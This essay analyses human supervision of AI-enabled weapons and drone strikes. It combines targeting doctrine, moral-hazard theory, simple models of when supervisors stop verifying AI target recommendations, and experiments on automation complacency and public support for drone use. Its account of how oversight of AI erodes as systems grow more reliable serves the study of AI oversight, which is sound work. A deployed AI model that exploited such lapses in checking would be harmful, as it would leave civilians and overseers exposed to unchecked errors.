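# Human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and the incentives of supervisors who bear little personal risk

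## What human oversight of AI-enabled weapons means and what supervisors risk

Human oversight of AI-enabled weapons means keeping a person in authority over an attack that software helped prepare or that a weapon could carry out by itself. That person is often far from where the weapon lands. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial. In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sat in a command post in North Carolina while a program scanned satellite images for targets. It picked out a tank and prompted them to confirm the choice. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

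The tank was decommissioned, so a mistake would have done little harm. In a war, the same confirmation could kill a family, and the soldiers who gave it would be as safe afterwards as before. They might face an inquiry, miss a promotion or sleep badly for years, or they might lose nothing. Armed drones first raised the question of whether such low personal risk affects how often and how carefully people authorise force, and software that recommends or attacks targets has raised it again. The two cases overlap only in part, because a drone can be a fairly ordinary aircraft with its pilot on the ground. Evidence about drone crews does not by itself show how people behave when they approve an AI's recommendations.

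A supervisor is anyone with authority to approve, stop or veto a use of force, from a head of government to the operator of a single aircraft. A supervisor's personal risk is whatever they could lose because of a decision: life, liberty, career, political office or peace of mind.

### Software that recommends and weapons that attack

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the approval to a person. The program in North Carolina was one. Current systems do much more than spot tanks. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions, including taking in all kinds of data, producing information tailored to a particular user, and automating some of the steps that carry out a decision. The system that recommends a target may therefore also write and send the order once a person has approved it.

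An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the US definition, which doesn't require AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some people even class landmines as autonomous weapons.

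Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems in practice by what happens after a mistake. An autonomous weapon that takes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is formally the last safeguard, but a weaker one than it appears, because the software's ranking has already determined which potential targets come to their attention.

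Oversight takes two main forms. A supervisor in the loop must approve each attack, while a supervisor on the loop watches and can intervene. The American Patriot air-defence missile allows both. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself, and a crew member watching can at most break off the attack. The important difference is that if the supervisor does nothing, the attack goes ahead in the second form but not in the first.

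The Patriot also shows that the same hardware can have an operator in the loop or on the loop, depending on how its users set it. Just Security describes a newer case, the Altius drone made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop.

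*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of American doctrine. The revision presents human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future prospect. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

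Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human control sometimes makes things worse. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Those pilots are in the aircraft and would go into the sea with it if the computer failed. The supervisor of a distant strike has no such stake in whether the machine is right, and the phrase "in the loop" does not specify what incentive that supervisor has to check it.

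### From detection to damage assessment

Armed forces divide targeting into steps that differ between manuals. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of these versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. US Department of Defense joint doctrine (2018) places a commander's decision before the mission begins. For the fast part of the process, the US Army targeting manual uses the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table combines these, using a suspected missile truck as the example.

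| Step | What happens | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A government decides to attack missile units and sets the rules for doing so | The political leader |
| List | Analysts or software nominate known sites and vehicles | An analyst who doubts an entry; the commander who approves the list |
| Find | A sensor picks up a vehicle that might be a launcher | An analyst who dismisses it |
| Fix | Analysts or crew establish where it is and what it is | Anyone whose identification the strike needs |
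| Track | A drone keeps it in view | An operator who sees it pull up at a market |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, estimate harm to bystanders and ask for approval | The commander |
| Engage | The operator fires | The operator, until the weapon is past recall |
| Assess | Analysts examine the damage | Nobody, as far as this strike goes |

In practice the phases overlap and repeat, but most of the later refusals depend on one earlier judgement, the identification of the target. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), holds that forces must always make the positive identification during the mission only in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets as they appear. It places identification in the "fix" step of that process. For a planned target, identification can come earlier, so the crew that fires may be relying on work done by people they don't know, some of it old.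 A strike on a girls' school in Iran in 2026 may have gone wrong in this way. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation, as Defense One (2026) reports, found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and had been fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016.

Decision-support systems can be used at nearly every step in the table, though Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting overall goals is still mostly an aspiration. An autonomous weapon carries out the steps from "find" to "engage" itself. People who would have had several chances to refuse are left with the decision to launch and any opportunity the design allows to break off the attack.

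There is also pressure to remove refusals because each one takes time. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes an analysis of Maven, the US military's targeting software, that describes the manual firing process as full of inefficiencies and openings for error. The stages it lists include "seeking permission" and "granting permission". These stages delay someone trying to hit a moving launcher, but they also give a person the chance to stop a wrongful attack.

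### Who stands to lose what

Supervisors work at three levels. A political leader decides whether to use force and how certain the forces must be. A commander approves targets. An operator or analyst identifies and watches the targets, and fires.

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 involved all three. The political scientist Sarah Kreps and the army officer Paul Lushenko recount it in Good Authority. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members. The strike was meant to hit the group responsible but killed 10 civilians, including children. Presidents had set the standard of proof for such strikes. Barack Obama had required "near certainty" that no civilian would be harmed, Donald Trump appears to have accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men, and Joe Biden was reportedly studying both. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central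 Command, publicly answered for the result and called it a tragic mistake. People under his command had watched the target and mistaken it for a threat.

Physical risk falls mainly on people at the lowest level. A pilot flying over hostile territory can be killed, but heads of government and senior generals seldom faced that danger even before drones existed. Moving the pilot to a ground station, abroad or at home, therefore removes a danger that leaders seldom shared. The move affects leaders by changing how many soldiers may die, which is an electoral risk for them.

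Supervisors still face the other kinds of risk, at least formally. Legal risk exists at every level, since anyone responsible can in principle be prosecuted or court-martialed, and the revised US doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. Kahn expects militaries to write rules making commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, much as they now do when a ship runs aground. Career risk, such as a reprimand or a lost command, is greatest for people in uniform. Politicians face electoral risk because they could lose votes over dead foreigners as well as dead soldiers, though Kreps and Lushenko doubt that American voters ask for much accountability of that sort.

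Watching targets on camera may even increase the psychological risk to operators. Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag argued in their 2014 book *Drone Warfare* that drone operators enjoy "leisure" in Thomas Hobbes's sense, freedom from the constant threat of death, and should use it to reflect on what they are doing. If so, safety could make a supervisor more careful, because a crew that isn't under fire can wait. Technology and Society's sceptical review of *Drone Warfare* cites the book's own figure that nearly 30% of operators suffer burnout. The reviewer suggests that watching a named individual in real time and then killing that person is more fraught than firing a shell at map coordinates. The burnout figure shows that the work harms operators, but not that this harm leads them to make better choices, since exhaustion can also make people careless.

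Refusing a strike carries personal risk too. The same review relays the book's point that legislators who vote against a counter-terrorism measure risk blame if an attack follows and get little credit if none does. A commander in Kabul in late August 2021 had a similar problem, with 13 dead already and a second bomber possibly on the way. Greater personal risk will not by itself make supervisors careful, because its effect depends on which mistakes they are blamed for.

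### Moral hazard, from fire insurance to drones

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. McCaffrey (2016), in *The Morals of Moral Hazard*, traces the term to the 19th-century insurance industry, where the standard example was fire. An insured owner might burn the building down to collect the money, or take less care with the stove. Insurers tended to attribute both to bad character.

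Mark Pauly argued in 1968 that insured patients who use more medical care are behaving rationally, since they get the benefit while everyone in the scheme shares the cost. Kenneth Arrow replied that conduct can be both rational and wrong, and gave the example of Judas Iscariot, who profited from his betrayal. Both points apply to weapons. Ordinary people, not just callous officers or cynical presidents, act differently when others bear the consequences. The fact that they are responding rationally does not excuse the result.

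The insurance analogy is imperfect because an insurer agrees to carry the risk, charges for it and can inspect the building, while a family living near a suspected militant has not agreed to the risk and cannot inspect anything. The economist Frank Knight's much broader definition, from 1921, fits the military case better because it needs no contract. Knight found moral hazard wherever there is "the assumption by one person of the consequences of another person's decisions".

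Kaag and Kreps applied the idea to drones in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a July 2012 essay for The Stone, the New York Times's philosophy forum. They began with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, murders the king and gets away with it. The ring makes the murder easy but doesn't justify it, and Kaag and Kreps thought the US government had confused ease with justification. The Obama administration had said that continued strikes did not violate the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on military action without Congress's approval, because they involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. Kaag and Kreps argued that when few soldiers die, there is little protest at home, and the war can go on indefinitely. In their book, they trace this argument to Immanuel Kant, who held that leaders answerable to their citizens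 will be wary of war so long as those citizens lose lives and money to it.

The peace researcher David Cortright had made a similar case some months before in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012). He argued that the availability of drones might weaken moral and political restraints on going to war, and insisted that he had never objected to keeping troops safe. The essay he was answering, Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity*, had argued that drones promise unprecedented protection for civilians and that Cortright objected to them chiefly because they make military force effective.

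### More strikes and worse strikes

That exchange can't be settled unless "too much force" means something other than "more force than before". Overuse of force means strikes that a person who counted all the harm involved would not approve. The count includes harm to foreign civilians, who cannot vote, as well as to soldiers, who can. It also includes the harm a strike prevents, such as the deaths a real bomber would cause if left alone.

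Force is overused when a government carries out attacks that someone weighing all the harms and benefits would refuse, so the number of attacks alone does not show overuse. Suppose a government that sends commandos on 10 raids a year buys drones and carries out 30 strikes a year instead. If that person would have approved all 30, the use of force has tripled without any overuse. If the number stays at 10 but commanders start to accept thinner evidence, and that person would have refused four of the strikes, there is overuse even though the total has not changed. A drone strike may also replace an artillery barrage that would have killed more bystanders, so harm could fall as the number of drone strikes rises.

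Kaag and Kreps complain of both more strikes and worse ones. Their claim about wars that carry on indefinitely concerns the number of strikes and is aimed mostly at political leaders. In a separate passage, which Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague* highlights, they argue that accurate weapons may let policymakers grow lax about who should be a target, while terms such as "terrorist" stay vague. They compare this to a skilled dentist who painlessly removes the wrong tooth. Similarly, an AI that locates vehicles perfectly would not fix a bad rule for choosing which vehicles to target.

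A wrongful death does not prove overuse either, because even a supervisor who weighs every harm will approve some strikes on good but imperfect evidence, and a few of those will kill the wrong people. To call the Kabul strike overuse, one has to judge what the evidence supported beforehand, how much time there was to gather more, and what waiting would have risked. Researchers can count strikes and try to count the dead, but they cannot observe what an impartial supervisor would have approved in the same position. Kreps and Lushenko, who find the moral hazard argument persuasive, concede that nobody can prove that drones lower the threshold for conflict.

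## How a supervisor's share of the cost changes the decision to strike

Two simple models can show how a supervisor's decisions change when other people bear most of the harm. One covers the decision to strike, and the other covers the decision to check an AI's recommendation. The numbers in both are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for real supervisors, and different values would change the results.

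### The strike threshold

Suppose a supervisor has to approve or refuse an attack on a target that may not be valid. Let

- p be the probability that the target is valid,
- B the benefit of hitting a valid target,
- H the harm of hitting a wrong one,
- s the share of H that the supervisor feels, from 0 to 1,
- C the cost of the danger to the supervisor's own side, such as the risk of losing an aircrew.

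The supervisor gains B with probability p, loses sH with probability 1 − p, and bears C either way. They will approve if

pB − (1 − p)sH − C > 0.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + sH) > sH + C. The strike threshold, the lowest probability at which the supervisor will approve, is therefore

(sH + C) / (B + sH).

Let B be 1 and H be 9, so that a wrongful strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The table gives the threshold for each of four supervisors. The last two columns are for a case in which each supervisor considers 100 possible targets, whose probabilities of being valid are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.

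| Share of harm felt (s) | Danger to own side (C) | Strike threshold | Strikes approved | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 36 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 71 | 13 |

Replacing the aircrew with a drone lowers C from 0.5 to 0. This reduction in harm is real and does not in itself distort the decision to strike, because no crew is at risk of dying. Even someone who counts all the harm should therefore lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, which doubles the number of strikes without any overuse of force.

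The problem arises when s is low. A supervisor who ignores four-fifths of the harm to strangers still doesn't want to lose a pilot, and will refuse some doubtful strikes for that reason alone. Suppose a target has a 70% chance of being valid. Leaving aside danger to the crew, the strike is worth 0.7 − 2.7, or −2, but a supervisor with s at 0.2 values it at 0.7 − 0.54, or +0.16. That supervisor would approve the strike with a drone but refuse it with a crew at risk, which subtracts another 0.5. Concern for the pilot had accidentally protected people on the ground, because C partly offset the neglect of H.

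How much it offset can be worked out exactly. The gap between the threshold of someone who counts all the harm and that of the actual supervisor is

(1 − s)H(B − C) / [(B + H)(B + sH)].

The gap shrinks linearly as C rises and disappears when C equals B, at which point neither of them would strike. Here C was half of B, so the danger to the crew halved the gap, from 0.26 to 0.13. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 with no crew at risk would also bring the threshold to 0.82, so this result is not a reason to put pilots back in danger.

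The calculation also assumes that the supervisor feels the whole of B. If they felt only a fifth of the benefit as well as a fifth of the harm, and had no crew at risk, the threshold would be 1.8/2, which is 0.90 again. Indifference to both therefore doesn't lower the threshold, which falls only if the supervisor feels a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. That seems plausible for a political leader, who can announce the death of a militant commander to voters who may never hear about dead bystanders. It's less obvious for a drone operator who watches both successful and failed strikes on the same screen.

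A lower threshold will not add many strikes if intelligence rarely produces targets with a probability p between 0.64 and 0.90. The model also treats p as fixed, but a crew in danger may fire in haste, while a drone crew can often wait for a better view.

### When checking is worth the effort

With a decision-support system, p comes largely from the software, and the supervisor has to decide whether to verify it. Suppose the AI recommends a wrong target with probability e. A check takes the supervisor effort k and catches such an error with probability d. After a wrongful strike, the supervisor suffers a loss L only with probability q, because often nobody will discover the mistake or trace it to them.

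Without a check, the supervisor's expected loss is eqL. With one, it is e(1 − d)qL. The difference is what checking saves them, so the checking condition is

e·d·q·L > k.

Suppose a check catches 80% of the AI's errors (d = 0.8), a wrongful strike does 100 units of harm (L = 100), the supervisor bears a quarter of that harm (q = 0.25), and checking takes effort equal to 1 unit (k = 1). If the AI's error rate is e, checking spares the supervisor an expected 20e units, which is less than the effort of checking when e is below 5%. The supervisor therefore checks an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and 2% of its recommendations end as uncaught errors. If a better AI is wrong only 4% of the time, the supervisor stops checking and all of those errors go through, which doubles the number of wrongful strikes. The unchecked AI would need an error rate of 2% to match the worse one with checking.

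This supervisor knows the machine's error rate and compares it correctly with what they stand to lose, so laziness or confusion doesn't explain their decision. Someone who counted the whole harm of a wrongful strike, say 1,000 on the same scale, would keep checking until errors fell to one in 800.

The expected penalty needed to keep a supervisor checking, qL, rises quickly as the AI improves. It has to exceed 12.5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, 31.25 at 4% and 125 at 1%. In this example, even certain punishment would not be enough at 1%, because L is only 100. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a similar result for paid workers who review AI output. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate pay rules can slow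 that growth, but no rule based only on accuracy stops it. An employer can keep raising pay for a while, whereas a penalty has a ceiling. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the AI's outputs, so that the reward for vigilance no longer depends on how often the AI fails on its own.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that an organisation may rationally delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one, or drop oversight and accept occasional failures.

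Checking can also stop abruptly as a supervisor's ability to spot errors falls. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or give it to the AI without verifying. The worker and the institution suffer different losses if the task fails. Small differences in how well workers spot errors can lead them to work in different ways, even if none of them misjudges the AI. The same is true of the checking condition. Suppose the AI errs 6% of the time. An analyst who catches 80% of errors finds checking worthwhile (1.2 against 1) and lets 1.2% through. A colleague who would catch 60% does not (0.9 against 1) and lets through the full 6%, five times as many. A commander who saw only their training scores would not expect so large a difference.

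### Who should have the final say

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation's choice between giving final authority to a person and giving it to an AI. The person chooses how much effort to spend on learning which of several projects is worthwhile, and the AI learns the same thing by itself with probability E. With the simple cost function the paper uses as an example, the person's best level of effort is 1 − E if the AI has final authority and 1 − βE if the person does, where β (at most 1) measures how well the AI's preferred project suits the person. If E is 0.8 and β is 0.5, effort is 0.2 under AI authority and 0.6 under human authority.

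So people work harder when they make the decision themselves, but they still work less as the AI improves. By analogy, a supervisor in the loop has more reason to pay attention than one on the loop. The analogy is loose, because the AI in the basic model either finds the right project or reports nothing, whereas a targeting system can recommend the wrong building. An inattentive supervisor then does more damage than one who only fails to help.

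Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI. In their example, if the AI decides and the person fully shares the organisation's goals, the organisation's payoff is E + (1 − E)², where E is the probability that the AI succeeds. The payoff is 1 with either no AI or a perfect one, but 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time. This last AI is worse than none because the person reduces their effort by more than the AI contributes.

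Applying this to weapons would be dangerous. In the checking example, an army that replaced its 4% system with the 10% one would halve its wrongful strikes if supervisors responded exactly as the formula predicts. If they kept approving strikes without checking, wrongful strikes would rise to two and a half times their former level.

The same model can also be used to argue for taking people out of the decision. Athey and colleagues find that when a person's goals differ enough from the organisation's, the AI should have authority however hard the person might work. This could apply to a supervisor who cares little about civilians, but only if the AI pursues the right goals. A government that gives little weight to foreign deaths could build the same low s into its software, leaving nobody further down to object.

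### The recruiter experiment

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when the AI is better. The paper's theory resembles the checking condition. A recruiter makes an effort only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt about a candidate, which happens less often when the AI is more precise.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 job applications for a software engineering post. They had to choose whom to interview based only on candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included test scores, so there was a right answer for every candidate. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters knew which they had. The first 12 applications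 were for practice, with feedback, and the last 32 counted. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI assistance | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
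| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

People with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than people with the better one, a large difference that is very unlikely to be chance, but they did not click on significantly more of the candidate's details. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.52). People with the weaker AI did better only on a 10-point scale that combined correctness with the recruiter's confidence, and that difference was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for time but not for accuracy.

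Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting every recommendation. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" rather than "well", and this wording may have affected behaviour as much as the accuracy figure did. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more hopeful about the result for time.

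As that criticism shows, the checking condition accounts for the errors people catch but not the correct recommendations they reject. When people reject good advice often enough, as these recruiters did, more checking makes the outcome worse. Experiments on advice about targets could test whether military supervisors do the same.

More recent evidence suggests that better software does reduce people's effort, but often not by enough to cancel its benefit. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true, with an AI's probability estimate on the screen. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave it a 50% chance. Fuller information from the AI still made them more accurate. In a follow-up experiment, participants were right 72.3% of the time when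 they saw the AI's estimate for each statement and 68.9% when they did not. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with both the theory of Athey, Bryan and Gans and the recruiter experiment. A better AI can therefore lead to more errors, as in the checking example, but it does not always do so.

Incentives affect whether people think for themselves. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) paid 180 people to classify distorted images with an AI's help. When a correct answer earned the same amount however participants reached it, they accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the task about 50% of the time. A flat bonus for solving an image independently cut that to 13%, and a bonus restricted to cases where the AI was unsure cut it to 20%. Accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Part of the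 reason was that people opted to solve the image themselves and then entered the AI's answer, at a rate that rose from 17% to 45% with the flat bonus. Some of them may have honestly agreed with the AI, but participants also admitted doing it for the money. A supervisor who gets credit for recording a check has the same temptation to record one without doing it.

All the participants in these experiments risked small sums on tasks involving CVs, trivia and pictures. The experiments show that people make less effort when an AI seems reliable, but they do not measure how far a supervisor would do the same when a mistake could kill someone.

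### What the models omit

Conscience is the most obvious omission. It can raise s, and it can add a loss that doesn't depend on anyone else finding out. Suppose knowing they had approved a wrongful strike would cause the supervisor a further loss of 25. Checking would then be worthwhile for them at error rates above 2.5% instead of 5%. This loss depends on learning what happened, so a supervisor who never sees the damage assessment may not feel it.

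Professional norms can keep people checking even when the effort is no longer worth it to them personally, because a trained habit takes less effort or because skipping a step is shameful in itself. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative maintains that norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. That may be right, but the advice comes from a model of paid work, and soldiers do many tedious tasks without extra pay. Norms can also favour speed, in which case a person who delays a strike violates them.

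Both models have a single decision-maker, but several people usually handle a strike. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight often has to be spread over several people and layers, with tasks explicitly assigned to each. The checking condition shows why the assignment matters. If the AI errs 10% of the time, one analyst's check reduces the share of wrong recommendations to 2%. A second check is then worth 0.4 to the person making it but costs 1, so a second approver who trusts the first will sign without looking. If each assumes that the other has checked, neither will check.

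The most serious omission may be the blame, F, that a supervisor may face for letting a real attacker go. B already includes the lives saved by stopping the attacker, so F covers only the blame. The threshold becomes (sH + C)/(B + F + sH), and with s at 0.2, no danger to the crew and F equal to 1, it falls from 0.64 to 0.47. The supervisor will now approve some strikes that are more likely to be wrong than right. Blame also discourages checking, because the target may escape during a check. If verifying a target gives it a 5% chance of escaping, and the supervisor would lose 100 if a valid target escaped, checking is no longer worthwhile for the supervisor at any error rate below 24%.

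## Whether weapons that spare soldiers lead governments to use force more often

Drones affect political leaders mainly by lowering their electoral risk. If voters punish leaders when soldiers die, a weapon that puts no soldiers in danger should make the public more willing to support an attack and leaders more willing to order one. Researchers have tested the effect on the public with experiments, but they study leaders mostly through records of what presidents did. Those records cannot show what the same presidents would have done without drones.

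### Public support for drone strikes

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, wrote 12 versions of a news story about a planned American attack in Yemen, and about 300 people read each one. The attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and it had one of four aims: to kill al-Qaeda leaders who were plotting to put bombs on airliners, to destroy missiles that threatened oil tankers, to save a friendly government from rebels, or to stop the Yemeni army from committing atrocities against ethnic minorities. According to the drone stories, no American personnel would be at risk. The air-strike stories described targets that probably could not hit an aircraft, and the ground-troop stories did not mention danger.

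Readers were more willing to approve an attack by drones than one by ground troops, whatever its purpose. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for three of the missions and about half that for counterterrorism. Purpose also mattered a great deal. More readers approved of sending troops against al-Qaeda than of using drones for any other purpose. Roughly 20% to 40% of readers opposed the drone attacks even though no American would be in danger.

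Drones had a smaller advantage over crewed aircraft. It was statistically significant when the aim was to protect tankers or a friendly government, but not when it was to fight terrorists or stop atrocities. This comparison deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a president without drones might send jets rather than ground troops. In that case, having drones may bring the president little or no extra support.

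Some, perhaps all, of the gap in support between drone strikes and ground attacks may come from what respondents inferred about the conflict. Leaders may prefer drones where ground troops would be in unusual danger, so respondents who learn which one a president chose may also draw conclusions about the fighting. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) tried to prevent this inference. In three new survey experiments, they led respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed.

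One of the book's authors took part in that test, so it can't be dismissed as a dispute between rival researchers. The earlier result may still help predict how people react to a real announcement, because presidents don't choose weapons based on the weather and voters can draw their own conclusions from the choice. But it is now much less clear that voters are persuaded by the sparing of soldiers.

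*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 experiment by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS asked 259 Americans, recruited online, to imagine a territorial dispute in which any aircraft their country sent had a 50% chance of being shot down. Nearly 52% of those asked about drones would send them. About 42% of those asked about crewed aircraft would send them, a strikingly high share given the odds. CNAS asked the same question of 656 people with more knowledge of the subject, nearly half of whom had served in the armed forces, and of 263 people in India. Both groups were also more willing to send drones, but by smaller margins.

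### When there is another way

The press reported the increase in support. A typical headline is TruePublica's *Drones ‘lower threshold of lethal force’ academic study finds* (2016). The article covers the 12 news stories that Walsh and Schulzke had described in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), a monograph for the US Army War College published three years before their book.

The article, by Chris Coles of the website Drone Wars, is more cautious than its headline. Coles quotes the two researchers' view that the effect may be weaker than critics of drones think. He also objects that none of the stories included an option not to use force. He cares less about whether people prefer drones to other weapons than about whether drones lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

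An experiment in the 2018 book addresses that question more directly. It builds on work by Aaron Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people tend to assume force is a last resort when nobody mentions an alternative, and that support for an attack drops when they learn of an alternative that could work. Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones would make people stop caring about alternatives. This would be moral hazard in a strict sense, because people would see no reason to consider other options if an attack put no Americans at risk.

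Walsh and Schulzke's participants, recruited online, read about a US plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. The Americans would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half the participants read that the US defence secretary had found the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and the rest that it had been difficult because they were likely to work. A good alternative made people 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to support the attack, and the drop was similar for drones, aircraft and troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not create a moral hazard, at least among the American public.

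That conclusion is compatible with the finding that drones raise support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people would support sending ground troops when nothing else would work and 45% when something else would. If using drones instead adds 15 points to both figures, they become 75% and 60%. A workable alternative still lowers support by 15 points, so it matters to people as much as before. But 60% now support a drone attack even when an alternative would work, the same share that would support sending ground troops when nothing else would.

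A politician deciding whether the public would tolerate an unnecessary attack would look at that last number. Walsh and Schulzke hypothesized that, where peaceful alternatives exist, an attack would have more support if it used drones. They describe support as roughly the same for the three weapons, but the regressions they report compare good alternatives with bad ones for one weapon at a time, which does not test the hypothesis directly. The estimates are also imprecise, and with about 380 people for each weapon, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in how much alternatives affected support.

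The scenario has another problem. The alternatives it mentioned were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops and flying in more Iraqi troops, neither of which is peaceful. Someone who preferred them to an American attack may have wanted less violence, or may have wanted Iraqis to do the fighting, which also passes the risk to somebody else.

The result is still evidence against the idea that drones make the public indifferent to whether force is necessary. It is harder to put in a headline than a rise in support, because the finding is that two drops in support were about the same size.

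Drones may even make killing civilians more politically damaging. In a further experiment, Walsh and Schulzke told some people to expect few civilian deaths from an attack and others to expect more. The outcome was the same for both groups, but those who had expected few deaths felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families. Support also fell when a planned attack endangered civilians unnecessarily, even if the target was a direct threat to the United States. A government that advertises its weapons as precise therefore gives voters a higher standard to judge it by. But this can restrain a leader only if voters find out whom the strike killed.

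### What presidents did with drones

Theories of bargaining between states give a reason to expect weapons that spare soldiers to increase the use of force, even without considering voters. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses equal to 10 by fighting. The stronger country expects 50 from war, so it will accept any deal worth more than that. The weaker one expects 30, so it will concede up to 70. Both therefore prefer a settlement between 50 and 70 to war. If drones cut the stronger country's losses to 2, it will demand at least 58, and the range of possible settlements shrinks from 20 to 12. The two countries can still avoid war, but a smaller misjudgment of each other could now prevent a deal.

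As drones became available, American presidents used them more. The number of drone strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from about 50 under George W. Bush to more than 500 under Barack Obama, according to *How Will Trump Wage War?*, an article by Macdonald and Schneider from early in Donald Trump's first term. They attribute part of the increase to Obama's aversion to risk, and say Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft.

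That judgement draws on Macdonald and Schneider's earlier study, *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017), which estimated Bush's and Obama's attitudes to risk during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013 by scoring the verbs in their statements. Bush's attitude varied with the situation, while Obama's stayed constant. The study suggests that leaders differ in how much uncrewed weapons appeal to them.

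Comparing only two presidents makes it difficult to separate the effect of a president's temperament from the effect of when he held office. Macdonald and Schneider acknowledge that Obama had more and better drones than Bush, and the public continued to support their use. Trump's record complicates the pattern further. Macdonald and Schneider saw early signs that he was more willing to take risks, and he approved a commando raid in Yemen in which an American serviceman died. He also authorised drone strikes there within weeks of taking office, so a leader can evidently like drones without being especially anxious about casualties.

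In the conference paper *Fighting in the War Room*, Chávez and Gannon (2023) look for the influence of elections in a much larger set of decisions, covering about 250 US military operations between 1989 and 2021. They ranked the means used in each operation by the danger to American personnel, from ground troops at the top to cruise missiles and drones at the bottom, and compared the ranking with the share of Americans who disapproved of the president a month earlier. Unpopular presidents used less dangerous, higher-technology means. The result held with three ways of scoring the operations. It also held when the analysis allowed for differences between presidents, so a contrast between a cautious Obama and a bolder Bush can't fully explain it.

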